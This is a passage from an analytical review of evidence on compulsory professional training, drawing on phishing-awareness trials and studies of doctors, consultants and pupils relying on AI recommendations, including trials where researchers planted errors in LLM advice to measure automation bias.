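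Teaching a lawyer when to trust an AI tool differs from teaching a single desired practice, because whether she should check the output depends on the document. A trial that only counted checks would give full marks to a lawyer who checks everything, even where checking wastes her time. To measure whether she checks the right things, researchers would have to know the tool's error rate on each kind of task and record whether people checked the risky outputs more than the safe ones.

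The trials also recorded behaviour, not beliefs. A doctor may start prescribing a recommended drug because her colleagues do, without changing her beliefs about it. This doesn't matter when a course teaches a fixed rule, and may even be an advantage, since the patient gets the drug either way. But a successful trial of this kind doesn't show that courses give people accurate beliefs, which a lawyer using AI needs whenever the rules leave something to her judgement.

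What professionals learn about AI can also go out of date even if they remember it perfectly. A lawyer who remembers last year's error rates for an AI tool may be wrong about the version she uses now, and a course that taught her those rates well may have made her slower to notice the change. A doctor who remembers only half of a course on a stable guideline still remembers something true. None of these reviews measured the harm of remembering outdated information, because the practices taught in their trials were not changing.

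## What happens when training is compulsory

Most trials of continuing education recruited volunteers, or practices that had agreed to take part. The typical course in those trials changed the behavior of about four practitioners in a hundred. A mandate could raise that figure by reaching people who wrongly think they already know the material and would never choose the course, or lower it by adding people who would rather get on with their work and don't listen.

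A firm can measure the effect of a compulsory course by training some of its staff first and comparing them with those still waiting. Measuring the effect of the requirement itself is harder, because it means comparing people who must train with people who may choose, and regulators usually impose a rule on everyone at once. Most of the good field evidence is therefore about courses that happen to be compulsory, and the best of it concerns phishing.

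### Why phishing is a useful comparison

Phishing emails imitate a trusted sender to get the reader to click a link, open a file or type in a password. Employers commonly respond by requiring a yearly course on computer security and sending employees fake phishing emails. In embedded training, anyone who falls for a fake email lands on a web page that explains the mistake.

Like a lawyer reading AI output, an employee reading email has to separate good text from bad text that looks just as good, usually while working on something else. The bad text keeps changing, so memorised examples become outdated. Employers also log every click, so researchers can study behaviour instead of quiz scores.

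The comparison is imperfect. A lawyer has asked for the AI's answer and can check it against a source, so she has more time and more reason to be careful than someone clearing an inbox. But an employee who doubts an email can just delete it, while a lawyer who doubts an AI's answer has to check it or do the work herself.

### The hospital trial

The most informative trial took place at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight monthly rounds of fake phishing emails sent to 19,789 staff, using ten different emails. The hospital randomly divided staff into five groups. In four groups, people who clicked saw a training page that was static or interactive, and general or adapted to the email that had fooled them. In the fifth, they saw only an error page.

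The trained groups' click rate on the fake emails was 1.7 percentage points lower on average. The difference was statistically significant, but the choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a fake Outlook password notice, while 30.8% clicked on a fake change to the vacation policy. On the vacation email, the click rate was 31.0% in the untrained group and between 29.9% and 32.0% in the trained groups. By the eighth month, 56% of the staff had clicked on at least one fake email.

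Few people read the training. The hospital showed the page to its staff, but they could close it without finishing. Over half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and people clicked the button at the end to confirm completion in only 24%.

People who had finished an interactive page had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than people who had received one but never finished. Nobody randomised who finished, so the finishers may simply have been more careful people. Ho and colleagues point out that finishing a static page brought no such improvement, which is some evidence that carefulness isn't the whole explanation. But the interactive pages required an answer to every question, and people finished them less often than static ones, so finishing one may have been a stronger sign of a careful person.

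Even if training caused all of the 19%, and the hospital could make everyone finish it, the gain would be modest. An email that fools 30% of staff would still fool about 26%.

The hospital also required every employee to take a yearly security course with videos and quizzes, much of it about this kind of deception. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently people had taken the course and whether they clicked. They reason that a useful course would have made recently trained employees less likely to click than those trained long ago, because earlier studies found that the benefits of such courses fade within months.

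This is weaker evidence than the comparison of training pages because the analysis excluded staff whom the hospital had never assigned the course, so it had no untrained group. A small benefit that lasted all year would have produced the same flat line. Although the course was compulsory, about 16% of staff were overdue for it in an average month.

### When a training page made things worse

An earlier trial had found that training did harm. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company who were sent eight fake phishing emails over 15 months. The company randomly chose half of them to see a training page whenever they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the others, and did something dangerous, such as entering a password, 2,730 times, compared with 2,155.

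A questionnaire gave a possible reason. Among respondents who remembered the page, 43% agreed that seeing it made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this is only tentative evidence. It suggests a risk for AI courses, since a lawyer who has taken her firm's training may conclude that the firm has vetted the tool.

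Reading the page was optional, and Lain and colleagues say they did not test mandatory training. Their result is evidence against a common way of delivering training, but it does not show whether enforcement would help.

In the same trial, warnings worked much better. The company put them at the top of the fake emails for some employees, and the group that saw a short warning clicked 1,427 times, against 3,964 for an equally large group that saw none. Longer warnings that listed the reasons for suspicion did not do significantly better. These warnings were never wrong, because the company attached them only to its own fakes. A real filter, or an AI system that flags its own doubtful answers, would probably help less because it would raise false alarms and miss some errors.

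### Training under threat

In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues randomly assigned 4,554 employees to nine groups and sent each person three fake phishing emails over six weeks. In some groups, anyone who fell for one received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. Those who failed again were ordered to complete the training within a week.

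The table covers people who entered details on at least one fake site. "Nothing" means the company did not even tell them they had failed.

| What followed a failure | People | Fell for two emails | Fell for all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning of consequences | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |

All three responses, including a warning that contained no lesson, worked better than doing nothing, and they did not differ significantly from one another. In interviews, most of the people who had failed repeatedly said they had not gone through the training page. Those who had read it said they already knew the signs of phishing, and blamed the volume of email and lack of time. Lain and colleagues conclude that phishing is a problem of attention more than of knowledge, and that the tests help mainly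 as reminders. But their design can't separate the effect of the reminder from that of the threat, because every warning contained both.

They also found that the compulsory training itself brought no significant benefit to people who had failed twice. I would not rely on this finding, because the percentages imply that only about 20 people in the warning-only group had failed at least two tests, too few to reveal anything but a very large effect.

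Training delivered the morning after a mistake worked about as well as training delivered at the moment of the mistake. Rewarding people with a box of chocolates for reporting phishing made no measurable difference.

### A compulsory course against no course

The most direct test of a mandate took place at an American financial technology firm. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) randomly assigned staff to three groups. One watched security videos and took a quiz, another did the same and then practised on sample emails, and the third waited. The course was compulsory, and 12,511 people completed the study. Each then received one fake phishing email within three months. The 462 people in the waiting group took the course afterwards.

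The click rate was 10.5% among trained staff and 9.8% among staff still waiting for training, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.450). Trained staff reported the email slightly more often (9.7% versus 8.9%), but this difference could also be due to chance. Practice on sample emails had no detectable additional effect.

"Does not work" slightly overstates the result. Only 462 people were untrained, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, running from a click rate about 2 points lower after training to one about 3.5 points higher. That range includes a 1.7-point improvement like the one at the hospital. The trial rules out a large benefit but can't distinguish a small one from none.

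The firm had to train most of its staff within the year to satisfy compliance rules, which left a small control group and made it harder to learn whether the mandate worked.

Rozema and Davis, however, found that training seemed to help more on hard emails than on easy ones, by more than 9 percentage points, partly because trained staff clicked more than untrained staff on the easy ones. They graded difficulty with a scale from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which rates how many clues an email contains and how well it fits the reader's work. Clicks rose from 7.0% on easy emails to 15.0% on hard ones. The training result matters if it is real, because the hard emails are the dangerous ones. But probably fewer than 200 untrained people received a hard email, and training had no significant effect overall, so the result needs repeating before anyone builds a course on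 it.

### Failures that halved

A year-long study of more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies in a European group had a different result from these trials. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky et al., 2025) was designed to test enforced training, which earlier work had not tested. Anyone who fell for a fake email had to complete a short corrective course before resuming normal work. New staff had to get eight out of ten on a quiz before they could use internal systems, and all staff retook it each year. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter.

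The study had no untrained group, so the fall could have causes other than the training. Tóth and colleagues randomly divided staff into 30 groups, but only to vary which emails people received and when. The most effective email fooled 36% of recipients and two fooled nobody, so a different mix of emails could change the average a lot. Staff may also have learned to recognise the company's tests.

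They also report that people who failed a test and took the corrective course were 70% less likely to fail again. But 70% appears to be the share of these people who never failed again, which is not the same as a 70% reduction in risk. Suppose training did nothing, and everyone had a 5.1% chance (the average over the year) of falling for each of ten emails. About 41% of people would fail at least once, and 78% of those would fail exactly once. A figure of 70% could therefore occur even if the course had no effect.

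The study's figures on new staff also give reason to doubt quizzes. Recruits made up less than 10% of the workforce during hiring periods but about 25% of the failures, so they were roughly three times as likely to fail as their colleagues. They had passed the quiz most recently, but they were also new to the companies and their emails, which may explain most of the gap.

Company logs can also mislead in the opposite direction. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 fake phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email, and so had seen the training page, clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not clicked. Much of this gap exists because some people click more than others regardless of training, so it would be a mistake to conclude from these figures that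 training more than doubles the risk.

After statistical adjustment, Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click followed by training raised the chance of the next click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked saw the training page, so the researchers can't tell what a click would have led to without it. A firm that gives AI training only to people who have filed something wrong will have the same problem. Those people will probably keep making more mistakes than their colleagues, even if the training helps them.

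### Knowing, doing and forgetting

Security training looks much more effective when measured by quiz scores than by behaviour. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) pooled 69 studies and found a large average effect, 1.02 standard deviations, on things that should predict behaviour, such as knowledge and attitudes. The estimate for behaviour itself was 0.36, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80. They describe this as a clear inability to change behaviour, but the interval is too wide to support that, since it includes both no effect and a large one. The results do show that a good quiz score is a poor guide to what people will do.

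The benefits also fade. Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, tested staff at a German state surveying office after a compulsory tutorial of three to four hours. Participants judged 20 screenshots of emails, half of them phishing. The researchers measured how well people told the two kinds apart, separately from any general tendency to be suspicious, which is close to what discrimination means for AI output. Trained staff did better than an untrained group straight after the tutorial and four months later, but after six months the improvement was no longer significant.

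The groups were small, with 34 people at four months and 37 at six, so the timing of the decline is imprecise. Participants volunteered for the test and knew it was about security, so their scores probably overstate how securely they behave day to day. Reminders at six months helped. People who watched a video or worked through interactive examples still did better than the untrained group six months later, while text reminders were less effective.

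Research on physical skills gives a similar timescale. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports, estimates that people who stop using a skill lose half their gain in accuracy after about six and a half months. Judging AI output isn't a physical skill, so this is only an analogy. A lawyer who uses an AI tool every day also isn't out of practice in the ordinary sense, though she gets little practice at judging its answers if she rarely learns which were wrong.

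On these figures, a yearly course would leave people without much benefit for about half of the year, and a class every two years would do worse. The hospital's yearly course may never have changed staff behaviour. If it had taught them something that then faded, recently trained staff should have clicked less than others, and they didn't.

### Doctors and opioids

Compulsory courses on opioid prescribing are the closest American medicine comes to mandating training on one particular risk. Several states introduced them as opioid deaths rose. Since June 2023, federal law has also required most clinicians who register to prescribe controlled drugs to declare once that they have had eight hours of training on substance use disorders. They do this by ticking a box on the registration form, and there is no federal exam.

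*Rules and Values* (Katzman and colleagues, 2014) reports on an early case in New Mexico, where more than 1,000 clinicians took a compulsory course on pain and addiction. Their knowledge, confidence and attitudes improved, and the total quantity of opioids dispensed in the state fell over the same period.

The design does not isolate the effect of the mandate. New Mexico tightened its prescribing rules at about the same time, and opioid prescribing across the United States peaked around 2012 and then declined, in states with and without compulsory courses. Comparing states that adopted mandates at different times would be better, but the effect of the courses would still be hard to separate because states tended to introduce them together with prescription databases and limits on the number of pills.

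The federal rule allows a cleaner comparison. Prescribers renew their registration every three years, so they met the requirement at different times, and their renewal dates have nothing to do with how careful they are. A researcher could compare the prescribing of clinicians who had just renewed with that of clinicians whose renewal was still a year or two away. Some in the second group would have trained early, which would weaken the comparison but not invalidate it.

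### Lawyers and compulsory hours

Most American states have required continuing legal education for decades. Schein, in *Mandatory Continuing Legal Education: Productive or Just PR?* (2020), and Sirota, in *Can Continuing Legal Education Pass the Test?* (2022), both looked for evidence that it makes lawyers more competent, and neither found strong evidence. Sirota drew lessons from research on doctors because researchers had studied the question in medicine but not in law.

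The lack of evidence that the required hours help doesn't show that they have no effect. Comparing states that require courses with the few that don't would be unreliable, because complaints against lawyers depend on how easy it is to complain and how actively a state investigates, and states differ in both. A state that requires courses because it takes competence seriously may also pursue more complaints, which would make its lawyers look worse. Comparing individual lawyers' records doesn't help either, because almost all lawyers comply, leaving almost no one to compare them with.

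Solicitors in England and Wales used to have to complete 16 hours of training a year. Their regulator let them opt out of this fixed requirement from April 2015 and abolished it in November 2016. Solicitors must now reflect on their practice, identify what they need to learn, and declare each year that they have done so.

This replaced a rule about attendance with one that relies on solicitors knowing their own gaps, which doctors, at least, are often poor at judging. It is very hard to establish whether the change left clients better or worse off, because the solicitors who switched early chose to do so and everyone else switched on the same day. Any later change in complaints or negligence claims could come from the new rule or from anything else that happened to English legal practice in those years.

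### An exam that seems to have changed conduct

The best evidence that a requirement can work comes from finance. In *Can Ethics Be Taught?* (2020), Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter studied an exam that many American investment advisers must pass to qualify. They compared the later records of advisers who passed it before and after a 2010 change, which cut the share devoted to rules and ethics from 80% to 50% and replaced it with technical material.

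Advisers who had passed the version of the exam with more on rules and ethics were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. The study compared advisers at the same employer, in the same place and year, which removes many other possible explanations, such as a firm's bad culture or a city's large number of elderly clients. These advisers were also more likely to leave firms hit by scandal. Kowaleski and colleagues argue that the exam taught particular rules and also shaped people's sense of what conduct is acceptable.

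Every adviser in the study had to pass one version of the exam or the other, so the design isolates the effect of the exam's content but not the effect of requiring an exam. Advisers who qualified before 2010 also differ from those who qualified later in age, experience and the markets they started out in. Kowaleski and colleagues tested whether a change in the kind of person taking the exam explained the result and did not find that it did, but the versions were not randomly assigned. Recorded misconduct also leaves out anything clients never noticed.

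Still, the adviser study followed real conduct over years of work and found a substantial difference, while the phishing training trials measured effects over a few weeks or months and found little or no benefit.

### Testing, timing and consequences

Candidates had to pass the adviser exam to do the job. They could fail it, so they had to study, and they studied what it covered. The financial technology firm's course and the hospital's yearly course each had a quiz at the end of a video, but neither course visibly changed behaviour. The companies in the year-long study refused system access to recruits who failed their quiz, yet recruits were still the people most likely to be fooled. The difference may be how much people have to learn to pass. Someone can get eight out of ten on a quiz about the signs of a phishing email without getting any better at noticing one on a busy morning.

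Timing seems to matter at two points, when people make a decision and before they start the work. Warnings on the email, which people saw as they decided whether to click, cut clicks by about two thirds, far more than any lesson did. Advisers took their exam before they had begun the work and formed habits. A yearly course follows the calendar and falls between these two points. If a course must be repeated, the German results favour a short reminder every six months over a long session every year or two.

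The consequences that worked were tied to what people did or knew. In the 2024 phishing trial, a message to an employee and her manager after a mistake did as much as a training page. A lawyer can lose her licence for missing her training hours, which is a far heavier penalty, but she faces no penalty if she attends and learns nothing. Lain and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that punishments attached to phishing tests do more harm than good. A lawyer who expects trouble for reporting a mistake with an AI tool may likewise keep quiet about it.

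None of these studies varied testing, timing and consequences separately. The adviser exam combined a real test, an early date and a serious penalty, and the evidence on it comes from one study in one profession. Its success gives some support to requirements that people can fail, but it is unclear which of the three features was responsible.

The exam also taught rules that stay true, and a rule to open every cited case would stay true as well. Knowing which of an AI tool's answers are likely to be wrong is closer to spotting a phishing email that nobody has seen before, the task on which compulsory training has the weakest record.

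## Trials of AI training for professionals

Phishing trials are only indirect evidence of what an AI course might do. A more direct test is to give professionals who have had AI training an AI system and cases like those they see at work, then score the results. Qazi, Ali and colleagues have run a series of such trials with doctors in Pakistan.

### Trained doctors with and without an LLM

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial of 60 licensed doctors who had taken AI training, including training on LLMs. Between December 2024 and May 2025, Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned the doctors to work either with an LLM and their usual reference sources or with the usual sources alone. Each doctor had 75 minutes for up to six written cases. Experts graded the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against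 each one, and the proposed next steps.

Among the 58 doctors who finished, those with the LLM scored an average of 71.4% per case, while those without it scored 42.6%. After adjustment, the difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Doctors in both groups took about ten minutes per case.

In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, an LLM helped doctors a great deal. Doctors in both groups had taken the training, so the trial doesn't show whether the LLM would have helped them just as much without the course. Their conclusion that the result underscores a critical need for AI education therefore doesn't follow.

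One way to assess the course's value is to compare these doctors with those in an earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024). That trial recruited 50 doctors in family, internal or emergency medicine and did not require AI training. Access to an LLM made no significant difference. The table takes the trial's scores from the review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The last column is approximate because it adds the LLM's reported lead to the relevant group's score.

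| Trial | Doctors without an LLM | Doctors with an LLM | LLM alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qazi and colleagues (AI-trained doctors, averages) | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
| Goh and colleagues (no AI training required, medians) | 74% | 76% | about 90% |

In the Pakistan trial, the LLM alone scored about 40 points higher than doctors without it, and doctors who could use it closed about 29 points of that gap. In Goh and colleagues' trial, the gap was 16 points, and doctors who could use the LLM closed two of them. The training may not explain the difference between the trials.

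But the Pakistani doctors also started about 30 points lower. A doctor who would score 43% on her own can gain a lot by copying the LLM's answer without understanding the system, while one who would score 74% has to work out which parts of the answer are better than her own. The trials also used different doctors and may have used different cases, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of training.

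The trained doctors also scored 11.5 points below the LLM working alone (95% confidence interval 5.5 to 17.5). Someone who knew nothing about AI would have outscored them by copying every LLM answer. So the doctors' main problem on these cases was relying on the LLM too little, even after a course that covered its capabilities.

### Trained doctors given wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues next tested what happens when the LLM is wrong and copying it is a bad policy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* covers 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. By comparison, New Jersey requires its lawyers to complete one hour of technology training every two years.

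Between June and August 2025, the doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional access to recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

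According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points on each case for giving three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against them, a preferred diagnosis and up to three next steps.

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
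| Preferred diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, a 14-point gap overall means a gap of about 28 points on the flawed cases. If, in addition, the 30% of doctors who didn't consult ChatGPT lost nothing, the rest lost about 40 points on those cases.

Scores also varied more in the flawed group, with a standard deviation of 30.5 points against 19.7. A uniform 28-point drop on three cases would have raised the standard deviation to only about 24. So some doctors probably caught errors that badly misled others, even though all had completed the same course.

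Qazi and colleagues go too far in attributing the whole gap to automation bias, because their comparison group had good advice on every case. A doctor in the flawed group who spotted all three errors and ignored ChatGPT on those cases would be working alone, while a doctor in the other group would still have correct advice. If doctors working alone would have scored 57% on those three cases, the gap on them would be the same 28 points even if nobody had been misled.

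That baseline is plausible, since trained doctors without an LLM scored only 42.6% in the previous trial, although the cases may have been easier this time. Some doctors very likely followed bad advice, as people do in most experiments of this kind. But the trial would have needed a third group of doctors working without ChatGPT to show how many of the 14 points come from following wrong advice.

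A group without AI would also show whether doctors do worse with a sometimes faulty LLM than with none, a question that matters more to a hospital. In this trial, ChatGPT's advice was wrong by design on half of the cases. The doctors who received it still averaged 73.3%, but nobody knows what they would have scored on the same cases without AI.

### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu wrote that wrong advice from a human colleague has the same effect. This is a fair criticism of the design, because the trial had no human adviser and so can't show that doctors defer to an LLM more than they would to another doctor who was equally wrong. Part of what the trial's researchers call automation bias may be the ordinary influence of advice from a source that is usually right.

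It is less certain that the effects are the same size. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people followed LLMs more often than human advisers, although the participants were not doctors and the questions were not medical.

Even if an LLM and a colleague were equally accurate, their mistakes would affect a hospital differently. A doctor has usually worked with her colleagues long enough to form a mental model of each of them, including who is weak on heart rhythms and who hesitates when unsure. With an LLM, she may have only her first few weeks of use to go on. A colleague's mistake also misleads only the few people who ask him, while a model used across a hospital can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks about the same kind of case.

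The reply bears on what a course should teach, because if doctors are too ready to accept advice from anyone, lessons on how LLMs work won't address the cause. Having doctors write down their own diagnosis before reading anyone else's would be a better remedy to test, although it did not improve final diagnoses when Xu and colleagues tried it with an AI system.

### What an untrained group would have added

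The trial with planted errors shows that doctors were still vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of training, or at least dependent on correct advice. It doesn't show whether the course helped. Testing that would require both trained and untrained doctors, with each group split between unaltered and flawed advice. The effect of the course would be the drop in performance that flawed advice caused among untrained doctors minus the drop among trained ones.

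The trained doctors lost 14 points, but the results don't show whether the course helped or hurt. If untrained doctors would have lost 28, the course halved the loss, and a hospital could reasonably require it. If they would have lost 14, the course did nothing, and if they would have lost 7, it made doctors easier to mislead.

An untrained group would also have shown whether the course had a downside. Training that makes doctors suspicious of an LLM may lead them to reject its good advice too, which would lower trained doctors' scores in the group with unaltered recommendations. Without untrained doctors for comparison, the trial could not detect a fall from 90% to 85%.

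This four-group design needs many more doctors than the registered plan of 25 per group, which was enough to detect a difference of 8 points. Comparing two differences is noisier than comparing two averages, so detecting 8 points would take about 50 doctors per group, or 200 in all. Detecting whether a course had halved a 14-point loss would take about 260 doctors in total. Recruiting that many doctors is expensive, but the training need not cost extra, because the untrained doctors can take the same course after the trial.

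Other research on health workers also leaves the effect of training unclear. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* surveyed nurses at one Romanian hospital at a single point in time. Nurses who knew more about the rules on AI were much more likely to use the hospital's warning system as its procedures required. Nurses who had taken governance training were also more likely to do so, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers weighted the groups to make them comparable. Knowing the rules may have led nurses to follow the procedures, or conscientious nurses may have been more likely to do both.

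*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) reports a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked on a diagnosis with a chatbot. Even after the lecture, they did not reliably recognize whether the AI's influence was helping or harming their reasoning.

Years of practice protect professionals to some extent from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, respectively.

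Even after reading a great many mammograms, the best readers were wrong more than half of the time when the AI was wrong. A course of a few hours would have to do better than that experience did. The AI in the experiment made errors much more often than a hospital would accept in a real product, so the size of the effect may not carry over to practice.

### The consultants who learned about prompting

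*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reports an experiment at the Boston Consulting Group that compared trained and untrained professionals using the same AI. The paper came out as a working paper in September 2023 and in a journal in March 2026. Three of its nine authors worked for the firm.

Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) describes an experiment with 758 consultants. After a baseline test, the researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a brief overview of prompt engineering (how to word requests to get better output). On an assignment that suited the model, developing and launching a product, consultants using GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks than those without AI, worked about 25% faster and produced work that human graders rated about 32% higher.

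The researchers chose the other assignment because GPT-4 would get it wrong. Consultants had to advise on a brand using a spreadsheet and interview notes. GPT-4 handled the numbers but missed an insight in the notes that changed the answer.

| Group | Correct answers on the brand case |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and the prompting overview | 60% |

On the brand case, consultants who had GPT-4 and the overview did worse than those who had only GPT-4, by 10.6 points. This is the only comparison in the experiment that isolates the effect of training. It suggests that training can do harm, though the gap could be due to chance. If the 758 consultants were split evenly among three groups and two assignments, each group on the brand case had about 126 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −1 to 22 points. The 13.9-point gap between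 consultants with no AI and those with GPT-4 alone is less likely to be due to chance.

Nobody tested why the overview might have hurt performance. Consultants who had just learned to write good prompts may have gotten more polished output and felt entitled to trust it, or they may simply have used GPT-4 for more of the work. In either case, the overview would have taught them how to get an answer but not when to doubt it. Harvard Business School's account attributes the result to over-reliance, which fits the 84.5% score of the consultants without AI, since that score showed that people in this profession could solve the problem.

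The experiment's results on AI capability are out of date. It used a 2023 model, GPT-4, and a case chosen to be too hard for that model doesn't show where current models fail. A course built on the brand case today might teach people to distrust an LLM on work it now does well. The finding about people has held up better, because the consultants had no obvious sign that GPT-4 suited one assignment and not the other. People using newer models still lack such a sign, although the assignments that are hard for the models have changed.

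The researchers picked one assignment within AI's abilities and one beyond them, so the results don't show how useful AI is at work overall or how often a consultant meets a case like the brand one. They do show a risk in AI training that covers only prompting, the kind many employers find easiest to offer.

### Short lessons with an untrained comparison

Schools have provided some of the better-controlled tests of whether a lesson on AI changes behavior, because researchers can teach some pupils first and others later. Because the pupils are teenagers, the results are only indirect evidence about doctors and lawyers.

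In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly gave 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school one of two texts about ChatGPT. The longer text explained how the system works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. The shorter one contained only a general introduction. Pupils spent about four minutes on the longer text and one on the shorter.

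The pupils then worked through eight mathematics puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Four recommendations were right and four were wrong, but all had to look trustworthy at first. Pupils could accept each recommendation or reject it and choose from the remaining answers.

| Text | Accepted correct recommendations | Accepted wrong recommendations | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
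| Longer (19 pupils) | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 points |
| Shorter (17 pupils) | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 points |

Pupils who read the longer text accepted fewer correct and fewer wrong recommendations, but only the fall in correct ones was statistically significant. If anything, they became worse at telling the two apart, since the difference in the last column shrank. They made about 3.4 bad decisions each across eight puzzles, compared with 3.0 among the other pupils.

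A general caution would be expected to have this effect. It lowers a person's estimate of how often the system is right, so she accepts less of everything, but it gives her no information about which answers to reject. In this experiment, a pupil who rejected a correct recommendation could not get the puzzle right, because ChatGPT's answer was no longer among the options.

The sample is so small that the true effect of the longer text on accepting wrong advice could lie anywhere between a cut of about 27 points and a rise of about 13. Puppart and Aru also left out five pupils who had spent less than 30 seconds on the text, which would tend to make the text look more effective than it would be in a classroom. They cite earlier experiments that found the opposite. In Morrill and Noetel's, a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, and in Chiang and Yin's, a warning that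 a system did worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. Puppart and Aru suggest that earlier studies may not carry over to LLMs because people trust simulated systems differently.

Longer and more practical teaching has had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* tested a two-hour workshop with French pupils aged 13 to 15, who did science problems with an LLM two days later. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information that the LLM needed. Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of these poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9%. They also judged the LLM's answers more accurately and got modestly higher scores.

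Unlike the Estonian pupils, the workshop participants rejected poor prompts more often without rejecting significantly more good ones (they accepted 74.4% of good prompts, against 79.2%). In the workshop, they had practised a routine on other subjects in which they predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, evaluated the answer, and revised if necessary. This is closer to teaching a fixed habit than to teaching an error rate, and continuing education seems to change habits most easily.

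The school assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups being compared may have differed from the start. Of the pupils who attended the workshop, 27 missed the later session, and the remaining 76 may have been keener than average. Two days is also a short delay, given how much the benefits of a phishing tutorial had faded after six months.

Some trials measure only what people report about themselves. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people took a tutorial in which they role-played an LLM going through training, and 133 took a control session. The tutorial group rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average and the control group at 51.4, a moderate difference. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups, perhaps because both sessions discussed AI's limitations. Self-rated literacy is a poor guide to whether people have become better at judging AI, so this result reveals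 little about how the tutorial affects their use of it.

### Warnings that give an error rate

A course could also tell people how often a system is wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this in three experiments with a made-up disease. Participants looked at images of tissue and decided which patients had the disease, based on whether dark or light cells were in the majority. The task was easy enough to do well alone. A simulated AI gave a recommendation on each of 60 images and was wrong on ten. All ten had the same 40/60 mix of cells, so a careful user could find the pattern in its errors.

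In the first experiment, 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, read that 80% were correct, or read nothing about its accuracy. As the task went on, students who had read nothing followed the AI's wrong recommendations more often, while those who had read "20% wrong" stayed cautious. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant in the second half of the AI-assisted images.

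Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the risk of error works better than emphasising accuracy. Their data support this only weakly, because the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly when compared directly. A safer conclusion is that giving an error rate helped compared with saying nothing.

The students also estimated the AI's error rate, which was actually 16.7%. Those who had been told nothing guessed 22.3% on average, closer than the "20% wrong" group (27.3%) and the "80% correct" group (35%), but they made the most mistakes on the images where the AI was wrong. They had noticed roughly how often the AI failed without learning to resist its errors, so their more accurate estimates gave them little protection. An exam that asked for the AI's error rate would have ranked the groups in the wrong order.

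In the second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and biases also reduced participants' tendency to repeat the AI's mistakes. The third experiment added a group that classified the images without AI. People who had both the AI and the warning still made more errors than this group, so the warning only partly offset the harm from the faulty AI. The Pakistani trial with planted errors lacked this comparison. However, the task in the image experiments was simple, and their participants had no professional knowledge to draw on.

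### Teaching people where a system fails

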